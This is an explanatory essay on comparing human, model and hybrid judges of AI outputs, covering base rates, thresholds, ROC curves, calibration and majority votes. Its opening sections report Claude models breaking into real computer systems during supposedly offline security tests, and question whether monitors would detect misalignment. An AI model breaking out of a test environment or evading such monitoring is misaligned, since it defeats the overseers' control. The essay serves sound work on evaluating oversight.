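# Comparing human, model and hybrid judges of AI systems fairly

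## What is compared when judges are compared

A judge is a person, an AI model or a combination of the two that decides whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Companies that build AI systems rely on judges to train those systems, test them before release and monitor them in use. People are slow and expensive at this work and models have become good at it, so researchers run experiments to compare the different kinds of judge. Many of these experiments conclude that one kind is better, for example that the model caught more errors than people did, or that people with a model's help did better than either alone.

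Results that rank human, model and hybrid judges are hard to interpret because the winner can change when the experimenter puts more bad outputs into the test, hires different people, or gives the model five attempts and each person only one.

### Why developers need judges, and why they must test them

In training, judges give feedback by marking the better of a model's answers, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. The best-known version, with people as the judges, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge's mistakes do a different kind of damage here because they change how the model behaves. If raters keep approving confident answers that contain invented references, the model learns to invent references.

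Developers need judges for evaluation, to decide which of a model's answers to thousands of test questions pass, and for monitoring, to look through the records of what a model did. The volume of these records pushes developers towards using models as judges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to run offline. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of model sessions, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to read the flagged ones.

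The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. How reassuring that is depends on what share of such incidents Claude would catch, and four cases are thin evidence on that point. A reviewer that catches only half of all incidents, each independently of the others, would still catch all four one time in sixteen. They were also incidents that earlier scans had turned up, so they may be the easy ones. (Anthropic's original, smaller search had overlooked one of the four, though only because it never covered the transcripts in question. Even a perfect judge cannot flag what nobody shows it.)

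The same worry applies to Anthropic's broader argument about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, pose a low risk of catastrophe. Part of the argument is that the company's own assessment of its models would probably have revealed severe and pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk is low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

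That is a doubt about a judge, because if the methods would miss serious misalignment, finding none is weak evidence that there is none. The review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. But METR (2026) had already raised this doubt in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.

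Someone has to test the judge, using cases whose correct answers they already know. They can get these answers from specialists who have far more time than the judge will, plant errors, or use problems with checkable solutions, such as a sum or a program that either runs or fails. Each method has drawbacks; planted errors, for instance, may be easier to spot than natural ones. All three methods get harder as outputs become more difficult for anyone to check.

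### Human, model and hybrid judges

The definition at the start is close to one that Sampura Research, a London nonprofit, adopted in 2026. Sampura counts as a judge any human, AI or hybrid system that assesses the correctness and alignment of an AI's behaviour, either in a conversation or over an AI agent's whole task. Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026) names Sampura's founders as Rishub Jain, Joshua Jacob and Alex Adams, all formerly of Google DeepMind.

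A human judge can be anyone from a crowd worker paid by the task to a specialist with several hours to spend. A model judge is a language model instructed to give a verdict. It may have access to a search engine, and it may answer the same question several times.

A hybrid judge is a fixed procedure that can take different forms. In one form, the person and the model work separately and a rule picks between their answers. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a hybrid that selects the human's or the model's answer to each item according to how confident each was. In another form, the person decides with a model's assistance. A Google DeepMind researcher explains the reasoning for assistance in the talk *Scalable Oversight*. Ordinary training methods assume that people can more or less evaluate what a model does, and that assumption fails once models know more than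 their raters. An assistant that points out possible flaws might let human supervision keep up with the models. The DeepMind team, which took fact-checking as its case study, is looking for arrangements in which raters and model together do better than either does alone, an outcome researchers call complementarity.

Combining two good judges does not guarantee complementarity. A person who is wrong wherever the model is wrong cannot improve on its verdicts, however high that person's average score. A mediocre rater could help a great deal if they are right about the model's mistakes and the procedure can identify when to follow the rater. An assisted rater may also defer, accepting the model's answer without checking it. According to the DeepMind talk, an experimenter would notice this when assistance raises the raters' overall accuracy but, on cases where the assistant is wrong, makes them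 less accurate than they would be unaided.

Sampura plans a public leaderboard that will rank its hybrid judges alongside human reviewers and model-only judges built on systems such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may judge AI best. Including people on a leaderboard is unusual. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* points out that most popular benchmarks still score a model without a human collaborator, so they cannot measure how well the model works with a person who needs to check its output.

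Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that a general benchmark for judges measures anything definite. She notes that researchers test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and that regulators do not declare it safe in general. Her objection seems right for a single overall ranking, but a leaderboard that reported separate results for each use would answer much of it.

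The word "alignment" raises another difficulty. Sampura distinguishes the judge from the specification, which states what the judge should check, and acknowledges that a perfect judge with a faulty specification would still let bad behaviour through. Sampura's intended cases include cultural bias and people's dependence on AI companions. Reasonable people will disagree about the right verdict in some of these cases, and in those cases a judge's score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

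### One hundred answers, twenty of them wrong

Suppose a developer collects 100 answers from an AI system, and a group of experts finds 20 of them wrong. The experts' verdicts are the reference labels, which the developer treats as true when scoring a judge. The base rate, the share of answers that are truly wrong, is 20%. The developer then gives the same 100 answers to a human judge and a model judge and asks each to flag the wrong ones. The numbers here are invented.

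| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 16 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Model | 12 | 4 | 60% | 5% | 88 |
| Rule that approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that a judge flags, which is 16 out of 20 for the person. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that a judge flags, which is 16 out of 80 for the person. A verdict is correct if the judge flags a bad case or passes a good one. The person therefore gives 80 correct verdicts (16 bad cases flagged and 64 good cases passed), and the model gives 88 (12 flagged and 76 passed).

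The bottom row shows how accuracy can mislead. A rule that approves every answer without reading it scores 80, the same as a person who found four fifths of the errors. Accuracy counts every case equally, so when most cases are good, a judge can score well by approving everything.

The person flagged 32 answers in all and the model flagged 16. Every judge has a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it flags a case, and lowering the threshold can only add flags, on both bad cases and good ones. So the person may have found more errors because they were better at spotting them, or only because they were more willing to flag doubtful answers. One row of the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The developer would need to know each judge's discrimination, which is how well it separates bad cases from good ones regardless of its threshold.

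### Three questions inside "which judge is better?"

The model was more accurate than the person on this test, judging 88 of the 100 cases correctly to the person's 80. To establish this, the developer only needs to score both judges on the same cases against the same reference labels. The result applies to these cases, this person and this set-up. It might not hold even for another 100 answers of the same sort, because the standard error of the gap is about five points if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, so an eight-point lead could be luck.

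Which judge is more capable under equal conditions? The table is silent on this. Suppose the person had five minutes per answer and no internet, while the model could search the web and took a majority vote over several attempts. The 88 and the 80 then reflect the working conditions as much as the judges. A fair test of capability would give both sides the same tools and a comparable chance to use them, and it would compare their hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, so that a difference in threshold could not pass for a difference in skill. It would also need suitable people, because a result about one hurried crowd worker is poor evidence about what humans can do. (What counts as comparable is a real problem. A minute of a model's time and a minute of a person's are hardly the same resource, and an experimenter who equalises money gets a different contest from one who equalises minutes.)

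Which judge should the developer use, at a given cost? Here equal conditions are beside the point. If the model can search the web all night for pennies, that is a genuine advantage and the developer should count it. What the comparison needs instead is prices, including the price of mistakes. Say the person costs $3 per answer and the model 5 cents, and each false alarm wastes $2 of somebody's time. For 100 answers, the person costs $300 in wages and $32 in false alarms and misses four errors. The model costs $5 and $8, and misses eight. Write *m* for the harm that one missed error does, in dollars. The person is the better choice when

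332 + 4*m* < 13 + 8*m*,

which is to say when *m* is more than about $80. For a chatbot that recommends films, the developer should use the model. For one that advises on drug doses, the developer should prefer the person, who was the *less* accurate judge on the test.

The $300 in wages could instead buy 60 model verdicts on every answer, which might or might not be better than one. Another option is a hybrid that runs the model on every answer and sends the 30 least certain ones to the person. This would cost $95 before counting the cost of mistakes, and whether it would catch more errors depends on whether the model is unsure about the answers it misjudges.

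People easily confuse questions about accuracy on a test, capability and cost. For example, an experimenter measures an accuracy of 88 for models and 80 for humans. The paper's title says that models outperform humans, and a manager who reads it removes people from the process. The measurement alone supports neither the title's claim about capability nor the manager's decision about cost, because it covers only accuracy on that test.

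### The choices that move the result

Seven choices account for much of the trouble, and one of them is the base rate. An experiment with 20 bad answers in 100 is convenient, but Anthropic was looking for a handful of incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. A false-alarm rate of 5% means four needless second looks in the table, but it would mean about 460,000 over the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed.

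Comparing judges also means comparing their thresholds for flagging a problem. Experimenters can shift these without noticing, for instance by telling raters to flag anything doubtful while giving the model a neutral instruction. Calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right, matters most for hybrids. A rule that prefers a model's "90% sure" to a person's "70% sure" works only if those figures mean the same thing for both.

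The next two choices are the budget, meaning the time, money, tools and number of attempts that each judge may use on a case, and the selection of the people. A sixth choice is whether to use a panel vote, which takes the majority verdict of several people or several samples of a model. A majority of five raters or five samples is a different judge from a single rater or sample, so a study that compares a panel on one side with an individual on the other partly measures the effect of voting. Voting helps only against mistakes that the members make independently, not against a mistake they all share.

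The last item is the reference labels, which every other number depends on. If the experts who labelled the 100 answers in the table had mislabelled five of them, a perfect judge would score 95, and a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100.

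## How base rates and thresholds decide which judge wins

Signal detection theory measures a judge's discrimination separately from its threshold. In this theory, a judge's accuracy depends on its discrimination, its threshold and the base rate. When two judges have similar discrimination, changing a threshold or the base rate can change which one is more accurate.

### Suspicion and the threshold

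Suppose a judge gives each answer a suspicion score and flags every answer that scores above a threshold. Bad answers score higher on average than good ones, but the two sets of scores overlap because some good answers look odd and some bad ones look fine. The hit rate is the share of bad answers that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that do.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with the eye disease glaucoma. The scale is the pressure inside the eye, and a doctor might treat any reading above 30 as a sign of disease. For a language model, the scale could be the probability it gives that an answer is wrong. For a person, it is how strongly they suspect an error, which an experimenter has to infer from their verdicts.

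Because lowering the threshold raises both rates together, a judge can catch more bad answers *and* raise fewer false alarms only if the humps overlap less. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. Two numbers then describe a judge completely, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

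d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the good and bad humps. The threshold lies −z(false-alarm rate) standard deviations to the right of the good hump's centre, and the bad hump's centre lies z(hit rate) to the right of the threshold, so d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell bad answers from good ones.

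The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the humps to the threshold. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the judge is quick to flag. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses these meanings. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how far accuracy can mislead. Two people take a memory test with 25 faces they have seen before and 25 new ones. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says "old" to 98% and 50%. The first person gets 84% of the test right and the second gets 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old" more readily.

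### One human, one model, two winners

In an invented example, a human judge flags 70% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, while a model flags 95% and 12%. If half the answers are bad, the human judges 84% of all answers correctly (the average of 70% and 98%) and the model 91.5% (the average of 95% and 88%). If only 5% are bad, the same human scores 96.6% and the same model 88.4%. With *b* as the base rate of bad answers, the human's accuracy is 0.98 − 0.28*b* and the model's is 0.88 + 0.07*b*. They tie when *b* is about 28.6%, so the model wins if the experimenter chooses a test with a larger share of bad answers.

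The human's d′ is 2.58 and the model's is 2.82. That gap of 0.24 is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 0.4 with 100 bad and 100 good answers. The criteria differ much more, at 0.76 for the human and −0.23 for the model. If each judge used the best threshold for a balanced test, the human would score 90% and the model 92%, so about two points of the model's original 7.5-point lead come from discrimination and the rest from the threshold. With the best thresholds for a 5% base rate, the scores would be 97.1% and 97.5%. The model is the slightly better detector in both settings, and it lost at the 5% base rate only because its threshold was wrong for that rate.

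A more direct comparison gives both judges the same false-alarm rate. With a stricter threshold, so that it flagged only 2% of good answers as the human does, the model would catch about 78% of the bad ones to the human's 70%, and it would win at every base rate. But the 78% figure assumes that the model's scores are spread equally widely for good and bad answers. If the spread for bad answers were a quarter wider, the figure would be 83%. If it were a fifth narrower, the figure would be 71%, and the model's advantage would almost disappear. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no verdicts alone are not enough to test this assumption, so an experimenter who has the model's scores should move the threshold and count how many bad answers the model catches.

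*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which mostly the judges' threshold changed. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations met all the customer's requirements and half broke one. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how the recommending assistant had checked its work. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, longer accounts cut the models' accuracy from 80% to 70%. The hit rate (flawed recommendations rejected) stayed at 99% or above, while the false-alarm rate (correct recommendations rejected) rose from 39% to 60%. The models had become more suspicious, but their ability to tell correct recommendations from flawed ones, measured by d′, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of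 the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed by about ten points.

It is less certain that d′ held steady than that false alarms rose. When a judge catches nearly every error, z(hit rate) depends on a handful of misses, and at exactly 100% it is infinite unless the researcher applies a correction, as Chen and colleagues did. Even so, anyone who wants to fix the judge needs to know whether its threshold or its sensitivity changed, because the remedies differ. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of threshold, so remedies for failing perception would usually not help.

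### The ROC curve

An experimenter can plot a judge's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The result is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the judge flags nothing, and rises to the top right, where the judge flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the judge along its curve. A judge that discriminates better has a curve closer to the top left corner.

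The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. It is the probability that a judge shown one bad answer and one good one will pick out the bad one, a test that involves no threshold. Under the equal-width assumption, the invented human has an AUC of 0.966 and the model 0.977.

Without a curve, two pairs of rates can be impossible to rank. Swets and colleagues describe a radiologist who calls for further examination when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This policy catches 80 of 100 cancers and sends 20 of 100 healthy women for further examination. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers and send 50 healthy women. The second policy does not show greater skill, because the values of d′ are 1.68 and 1.64, so the two pairs lie on almost the same curve and only the threshold differs.

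The experimenter traces a person's curve by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. A six-point scale from "surely fine" to "surely wrong" gives five possible thresholds and so five points on the curve. A model can supply a score in the same way. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models over 168,000 trials and found that raising temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed their discrimination as well as their thresholds, so temperature is a poor way to vary the threshold alone.

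The AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including ones no developer would tolerate, which is a weakness for monitoring. If two judges' ROC curves cross, the judge with the larger AUC can perform worse at the strict thresholds that matter when bad outputs are rare.

### The threshold that costs least

Better discrimination is always welcome, but the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being bad. Passing it risks a miss, at an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Flagging it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

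*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the judge should flag anything more likely bad than good. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the judge should flag anything with at least a 5% chance of being bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

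Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. Suppose checking a flagged answer takes $2 of someone's time, whether the answer is good or bad, and an uncaught error does $40 of damage. Catching the error still costs $2, so C(miss), the extra cost of missing it, is $38, and the threshold is 2/(2 + 38), or 5%.

The rule needs a probability that fits the setting where the judge will be used. A model tuned on a balanced set might give a 90% probability that an answer is bad, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 5% of answers are bad in use, Elkan's correction multiplies those odds by 5/95, which gives a probability of about 32%. If missing a bad answer is as harmful as flagging a good one, the judge should now pass an answer that it would have flagged in the test. The correction assumes that only the share of bad answers has changed, and that good and bad answers each look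 the same as before.

As in the earlier example of drug doses, the less accurate judge can be the better choice when one kind of error is worse than the other. At a 5% base rate, the invented human is more accurate than the model by eight points. Per 100 answers, the model misses 1.25 fewer bad answers than the human (it misses 5% of them and the human 30%) but raises 9.5 more false alarms. At its current threshold, the model is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At the same base rate, the human's current threshold is the best one for that human if a miss is about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the model's is the best one for the model if a miss is about 37 times as bad.

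Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation for their overseers. The longer accounts eliminated a 1.4% miss rate but raised the false alarm rate by 21 percentage points. With equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, they were therefore worthwhile only if a miss was at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 5% of the recommendations were flawed, a miss would have to be at least about 285 times as harmful.

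### When bad answers are rare

People who act on a judge's flags need to know what share of the flagged answers are bad. That share falls quickly as bad answers become rare.

| Base rate | Human's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Human's flags that are correct | Model's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0% | 91.5% | 97% | 89% |
| 28.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93% | 76% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 65% | 29% |
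| 1% | 97.7% | 88.1% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 88.0% | 3% | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the human is right 98% of the time, but 97% of their flags are wrong. The 98% figure is more likely to appear in a summary.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the model's flags correct, but it also misses more bad answers. If one answer in a thousand is bad, a model strict enough for half of its flags to be correct would catch only about a quarter of the bad answers. (That figure assumes that the normal curves hold far out in their tails, where they are least reliable.) When bad answers are this rare, a developer usually does better to treat a flag as a reason for a second, more careful look. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar practice among radiologists, who learned to read all X-rays leniently and then reread the suspicious ones strictly, once they understood that differing thresholds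 partly explained why they disagreed about the same images.

### A whole curve against a single point

Experimenters usually have scores from the model but only yes/no verdicts from people. So they draw the model's ROC curve, mark the humans' average hit and false-alarm rates as one point, and observe that the point falls below the curve. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) describes it as common practice to compare a machine's curve with a human's pair of rates.

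It is legitimate to compare one person's rates with the model's curve. If that person's rates lie below the curve, some threshold exists at which the model would catch more errors with the same false alarms, although somebody still has to find that threshold before the model goes into use. Comparing the curve with an average of several people's rates can mislead. Suppose a colleague of the invented human flags 98% of bad answers and 30% of good ones. The colleague is far more suspicious but has the same d′ of 2.58. Averaging the two people's rates gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which corresponds to a d′ of only 1.99. Either person, with a threshold that gave 16% false alarms, would catch 94% of the bad answers. A model with a d′ of 2.2 is a worse detector than either of them, yet its curve passes above their average.

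This happens because ROC curves bend. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on such a curve lies below it. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a group of decision makers who are all near one curve but use different cutoffs. Their average falls visibly below the machine's curve.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalysed well-known medical studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, Esteva and colleagues had compared a skin cancer classifier with 22 dermatologists. The model appeared to do better because the dermatologists' average point lay inside its curve, but only 4 of the 22 were worse than that average. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve through the individual dermatologists' results, using a standard method for pooling diagnostic test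 data. The area under it was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the model, so the dermatologists now appeared to do better.

That reanalysis has three weaknesses. The two researchers read the dermatologists' results off a published graph by eye, the model's area came without a confidence interval, and the summary curve extends to thresholds that few of the dermatologists used. It is better evidence that the model's lead was an artefact than that the dermatologists were superior. For CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, averaging did little harm, but the evidence for the model's claimed advantage was weak because the comparison included only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The area was 0.77 for the model and 0.73 for the radiologists, whose interval of 0.66 to 0.83 included the model's area.

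Collecting ratings from people would make it possible to compare a human curve with a model's. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that doctors in practice make yes-or-no decisions, and that an unfamiliar scale may change how they work. This objection is weaker for people who rate AI outputs, since many of them already use scales.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

An experimenter who has the model's scores and the reference labels can try every threshold and report the one with the best result. That result is partly luck, because the chosen threshold fits chance features of the sample as well as the real difference between good and bad cases, and those chance features will not recur in the next sample.

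*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect on a questionnaire that screens for depression. The best cutoff in the whole population was a score of 8. In samples of 100 people, the apparent best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and using it overstated the hit rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. In samples of 1,000, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11 and the average overstatement fell to 1.8 points. When the researchers fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average estimates matched the population's.

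On a balanced test, a 6.4-point difference in hit rate changes accuracy by about three points, more than the two points that separate the invented judges when each uses its best threshold. Human judges don't get this advantage, because their verdicts are final and nobody recalculates their scores as if they had been a little more suspicious. Trying twenty prompts on the test set and reporting the best one gives a model the same sort of advantage, even if there is no explicit threshold.

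The solution is to choose the threshold on separate cases and then keep it fixed. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, comes with two preset thresholds, so outsiders can test it at either one without setting their own. The same applies to a hybrid judge's routing threshold, such as the confidence of 0.62 in one of the experiments discussed later.

### Balanced test sets

Experimenters can estimate a judge's hit rate more precisely by filling half of a test with bad cases. Suppose experts can label 1,000 answers. If 1% of the answers are bad, the test will contain about ten bad ones, and an estimate of a 70% hit rate will have a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 500 bad answers, that standard error falls to 2 points, while the standard error of a 2% false-alarm rate rises only from about 0.4 to 0.6 points. At the original 1% rate, the experts would have to label about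 50,000 answers to find 500 bad ones.

So a balanced set is an efficient way to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but it is unfair to report the accuracy on that set as if it would hold in use. Readers need both rates to work out the accuracy at other base rates, as in the table above. If they have only "91.5% against 84%", they will probably choose the wrong judge for a stream of answers in which one in twenty is bad.

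The defence is weaker when bad cases are very rare. False alarms then matter most, and 500 good answers are too few to estimate their rate precisely. If the judge flags none of the 500, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, that rate would produce about six false flags for every bad answer in the stream.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. A hit rate from a balanced test may therefore overstate the share of targets people would catch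 when targets are rare.

Much of the change seems to come from a shift in threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, and it used bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. If the invented human raised their threshold for flagging an answer by half a standard deviation when bad answers fell to 5%, their hit rate would drop from 70% to 51%. Their accuracy would still rise from 96.6% to 97.0%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would see an improvement.

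All of this evidence comes from visual search, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in people who read AI outputs for errors. A model that judges each answer in a fresh session cannot notice that bad answers have become rare, so its error rates should carry over from test to monitoring better than a person's, provided the answers are of the same kind. This is an advantage for models in monitoring that a balanced test does not show.

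To study how people judge when bad answers are rare, an experimenter has to show them good answers almost every time. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Even at 1%, a person who needs ten minutes per answer would see only two or three bad ones in a forty-hour week.

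## Calibration, panel votes and imperfect reference labels

About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated judge rates as 80% likely to be bad are bad. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If half the answers in a test are bad, a judge that rates every answer as 50% likely to be bad is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish bad answers from good ones.

### The Brier score

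The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a bad answer counts as 1 and a good one as 0. Lower is better, and the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. If an answer has a probability *q* of being bad and the judge states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a judge cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

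Suppose half of 100 answers are bad. A judge says "80%" about 50 answers, of which 35 are bad, and "20%" about the other 50, of which 15 are bad. Its Brier score is 0.22, and the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the judge's probability that answers in a group are bad and the share that actually were. The judge gave 80% where the actual share was 70%, and 20% where it was 30%, so reliability is 0.1², or 0.01. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of bad answers and the overall base rate. Here it is 0.2², or 0.04, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate *b* and equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 on a balanced test.

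The last part, uncertainty, depends on the base rate, which can mislead anyone who compares studies. At a 5% base rate it is only 0.0475, so a judge that assigns a probability of 5% to every item scores 0.0475, which looks far better than 0.22. Brier scores from tests with different base rates are not comparable unless the experimenter also reports the parts.

### A slider and a share of samples

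Experimenters usually measure people's confidence by asking them to move a slider or type a percentage. For a model, they often ask the same question ten times and take the share of samples that agree. These methods measure different things, even when both give 80%. The slider records how likely the person thinks they are to be right, while the share records how consistently the model repeats an answer. A model can give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Lowering the temperature raises the share without adding evidence, and a small number of samples makes the share noisy. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time in the long run, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

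People's sliders have their own problems. One person's 80% is another's 95%, and many people stick to round numbers. (The next section covers the calibration of human judges in debates.)

A fair comparison can start with the AUC, which depends only on how each judge orders the cases and so needs no common scale. To compare probabilities, the experimenter has to convert people's stated confidence and the model's share of agreeing samples into observed frequencies of being right. Suppose that, on a set of labelled cases, people who chose 80% were right 70% of the time, and the model was right 65% of the time when nine samples out of ten agreed. A hybrid that follows the more confident judge would follow the model here, even though the person is more likely to be right. After replacing each raw figure with its observed frequency, the experimenter can compute both Brier scores on fresh cases.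 Both judges should get the same number of labelled cases for the conversion. This is difficult for people, because one person rarely judges enough cases to have a scale of their own, and a pooled scale treats cautious and bold raters alike.

### Confidence after a change of base rate

Elkan's correction, from the previous section, adjusts a judge's confidence when the base rate changes, and counting cases shows why it works. A judge that gives every answer either an 80% or a 20% chance of being bad, and is perfectly calibrated when half the answers are bad, must give 80% to four fifths of the bad answers and one fifth of the good ones. At those rates, if only five of 100 answers are bad, the judge gives 80% to about four bad answers and 19 good ones, so only 4 of those 23, or about 17%, are bad.

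For any pair of base rates, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [*b*(new) / (1 − *b*(new))] ÷ [*b*(old) / (1 − *b*(old))]

Suppose a judge is calibrated on a sample where half the outputs are faulty, then used where only 5% are. If it gives an output an 80% chance of being faulty, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × (5/95) ÷ (50/50), or 4 to 19, which is a probability of about 17%. A 20% chance shrinks to 1 in 77, or about 1.3%. The judge's flags therefore deserve much less confidence than its stated probabilities suggest, and its approvals deserve more.

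Without the correction, this judge has a Brier score of 0.16 at the new base rate, much worse than the 0.0475 from always predicting 5%. With the correction, it scores 0.043. The judge has useful information in both cases, but the uncorrected probabilities obscure it. A routing rule with a fixed confidence cutoff has the same problem, because the cutoff divides the cases differently when the base rate changes.

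The formula assumes that the judge has not adjusted its old figures. A person who has noticed that bad answers are rare may already have lowered their figures, in which case the formula would correct for that rarity a second time.

### What a majority vote adds

If five judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are. The chance of that is

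10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ = 89.6%.

This arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), under which a large enough panel of independent judges is almost certain to be right if each judge is better than chance. Real panels gain less accuracy from added judges than the theorem implies.

One reason is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy 70% of cases and 40% of the time on the rest. Each judge's average accuracy is still 75%. Voting raises accuracy on the easy cases to 99.1% but lowers it to 31.7% on the hard ones, where the majority is usually wrong. Overall, the panel is right 78.9% of the time, a gain of about four points instead of nearly fifteen.

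Judges may also share misconceptions. A standard formula converts *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

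Kohli also estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. That comparison favors people, because Kohli sampled their votes from the same 100 labels that defined the right answer. People's most common answer was therefore correct by definition, so a misconception that most of them shared could not count as an error.

Better models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%.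 The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel holds, but a simple majority vote may not use that evidence well.

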